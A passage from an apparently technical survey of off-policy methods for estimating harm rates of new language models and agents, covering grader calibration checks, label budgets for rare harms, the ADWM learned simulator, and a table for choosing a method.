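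The calibration may not suit the new model. To test whether it carries over, Landesberg and Narayan obtain reliable labels for a small sample of *new* responses and check whether the average error is zero:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[y-f(s,x)\big]=0,$$

where $s$ is the cheap score and $y$ the reliable label. The calibration passed for the identical copy, the larger model and the changed system prompt. It failed for the deliberately unhelpful policy, whose true quality was 0.31 lower than the calibrated scores suggested, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a failure, the team has to recalibrate with labels from the new model or refrain from reporting a rate.

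This test needs many more labels when harms are rare. At a harm rate of 0.1%, 250 random responses have a 78% chance of containing no harm, so a grader that misses every harm would usually pass. If a grader misses half the harms, the team needs about 6,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case. The team would need fewer labels if it selected responses to label by risk, as Pinterest does.

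Adding weighted corrections from the old responses did not improve the estimates further, although Landesberg and Narayan expected it to. The doubly robust version, which includes these corrections, ordered 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for new responses and the calibrated grader alone. They attribute this to low overlap, which makes the weighted correction mostly noise. The difference is too small to show that weighting does harm. The old data were useful for calibrating the grader but added nothing as weighted outcomes. Correcting a grader with labels from similar responses did reduce the error in Xiang and colleagues' work, so the result may not apply to every kind of weight.

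### Learned simulators of agent runs

If an agent's environment is too expensive or risky to use, a team can train a model to imitate it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* proposes a simulator called ADWM. It learns from logged runs what an environment returns after each action, such as the next web page after a click. At each step of a simulated run, the new agent chooses an action, the simulator generates the next observation, and a separate predictor estimates the reward. Averaging the predicted rewards over many runs gives the estimate.

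The simulator generates a compressed version of each observation with a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In simulators that write text token by token, an early mistake affects the rest of the observation. Diffusion avoids this source of error, but errors can still accumulate from one observation to the next.

ADWM also steers each observation towards situations that suit the new agent. At full strength, the steering favours an observation in proportion to

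$$\mathbb E_{\text{logged runs}}\Big[\prod_{u>t}\pi(a_u\mid x_u)\Big],$$

the average probability that the new agent would take the actions that follow in runs like the logged ones. A real website responds to a click in the same way whoever made it. An exact correction for the change of agent would also divide by the old agent's probabilities, but ADWM treats those as unknown and leaves them out. This keeps the simulation close to the logged data, as the paper intends. It could also understate harm, because the simulator favours situations in which the new agent would behave as the old ones did.

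The paper reports that ADWM ranked agents accurately on a range of multi-turn tasks and did better than standard off-policy estimators. This supports using ADWM to compare candidates, but a bias that affects all of them equally would make every estimated harm rate wrong without changing the ranking.

### Choosing a method

The table starts with the kind of harm because that determines whether new responses can replace logged outcomes. For severe harms too rare to appear in an ordinary sample, the team needs the designed sampling described earlier, whichever row applies.

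| Harm to measure | Overlap | Access | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that an automatic grader can judge from the response | New traffic resembles the old prefixes | New model and private logs | Replay and grade; also replay the old model to find faults in the test environment |
| Harm that only experts can judge reliably | New traffic resembles the old prefixes | New model, old expert labels and a budget for new ones | Replay with a calibrated grader and test whether the calibration carries over |
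| Harm that only experts can judge reliably | New responses are close in meaning to labelled old ones | New responses and old labels, but no new labels | Correct the grader with labels from similar responses, after checking the distances |
| Harm that a grader can judge from the response | Unknown | New model, but no private logs | Replay public conversations and treat the results as rough |
| A user's reaction or a later effect | The old system often took the new action | Logged outcomes and probabilities | Strict-match or doubly robust weights |
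| A user's reaction or a later effect | The old system rarely took the new action | Logged outcomes and probabilities | Strict-match weights with an upper limit; partial weights only with a stated limit on their bias |
| A user's reaction or a later effect | The old system never took the new action | Ability to run a live experiment | A small randomised experiment if the risk is acceptable; otherwise a range from best to worst case |
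| Harm that builds up over several turns | The new model leads users to ask different follow-up questions | New model and simulated users | Simulated conversations to find failures, then a gradual release to measure the rate |
| A harmful action by an agent with tools | Old tasks resemble the new ones | New agent, saved files and a tool simulator | Replay both agents in the same simulator and compare them |
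| The result of a whole agent run | Logged runs cover the situations the new agent will reach | New agent and logs, but no safe test environment | A learned simulator, to rank candidates but not to certify a harm rate |
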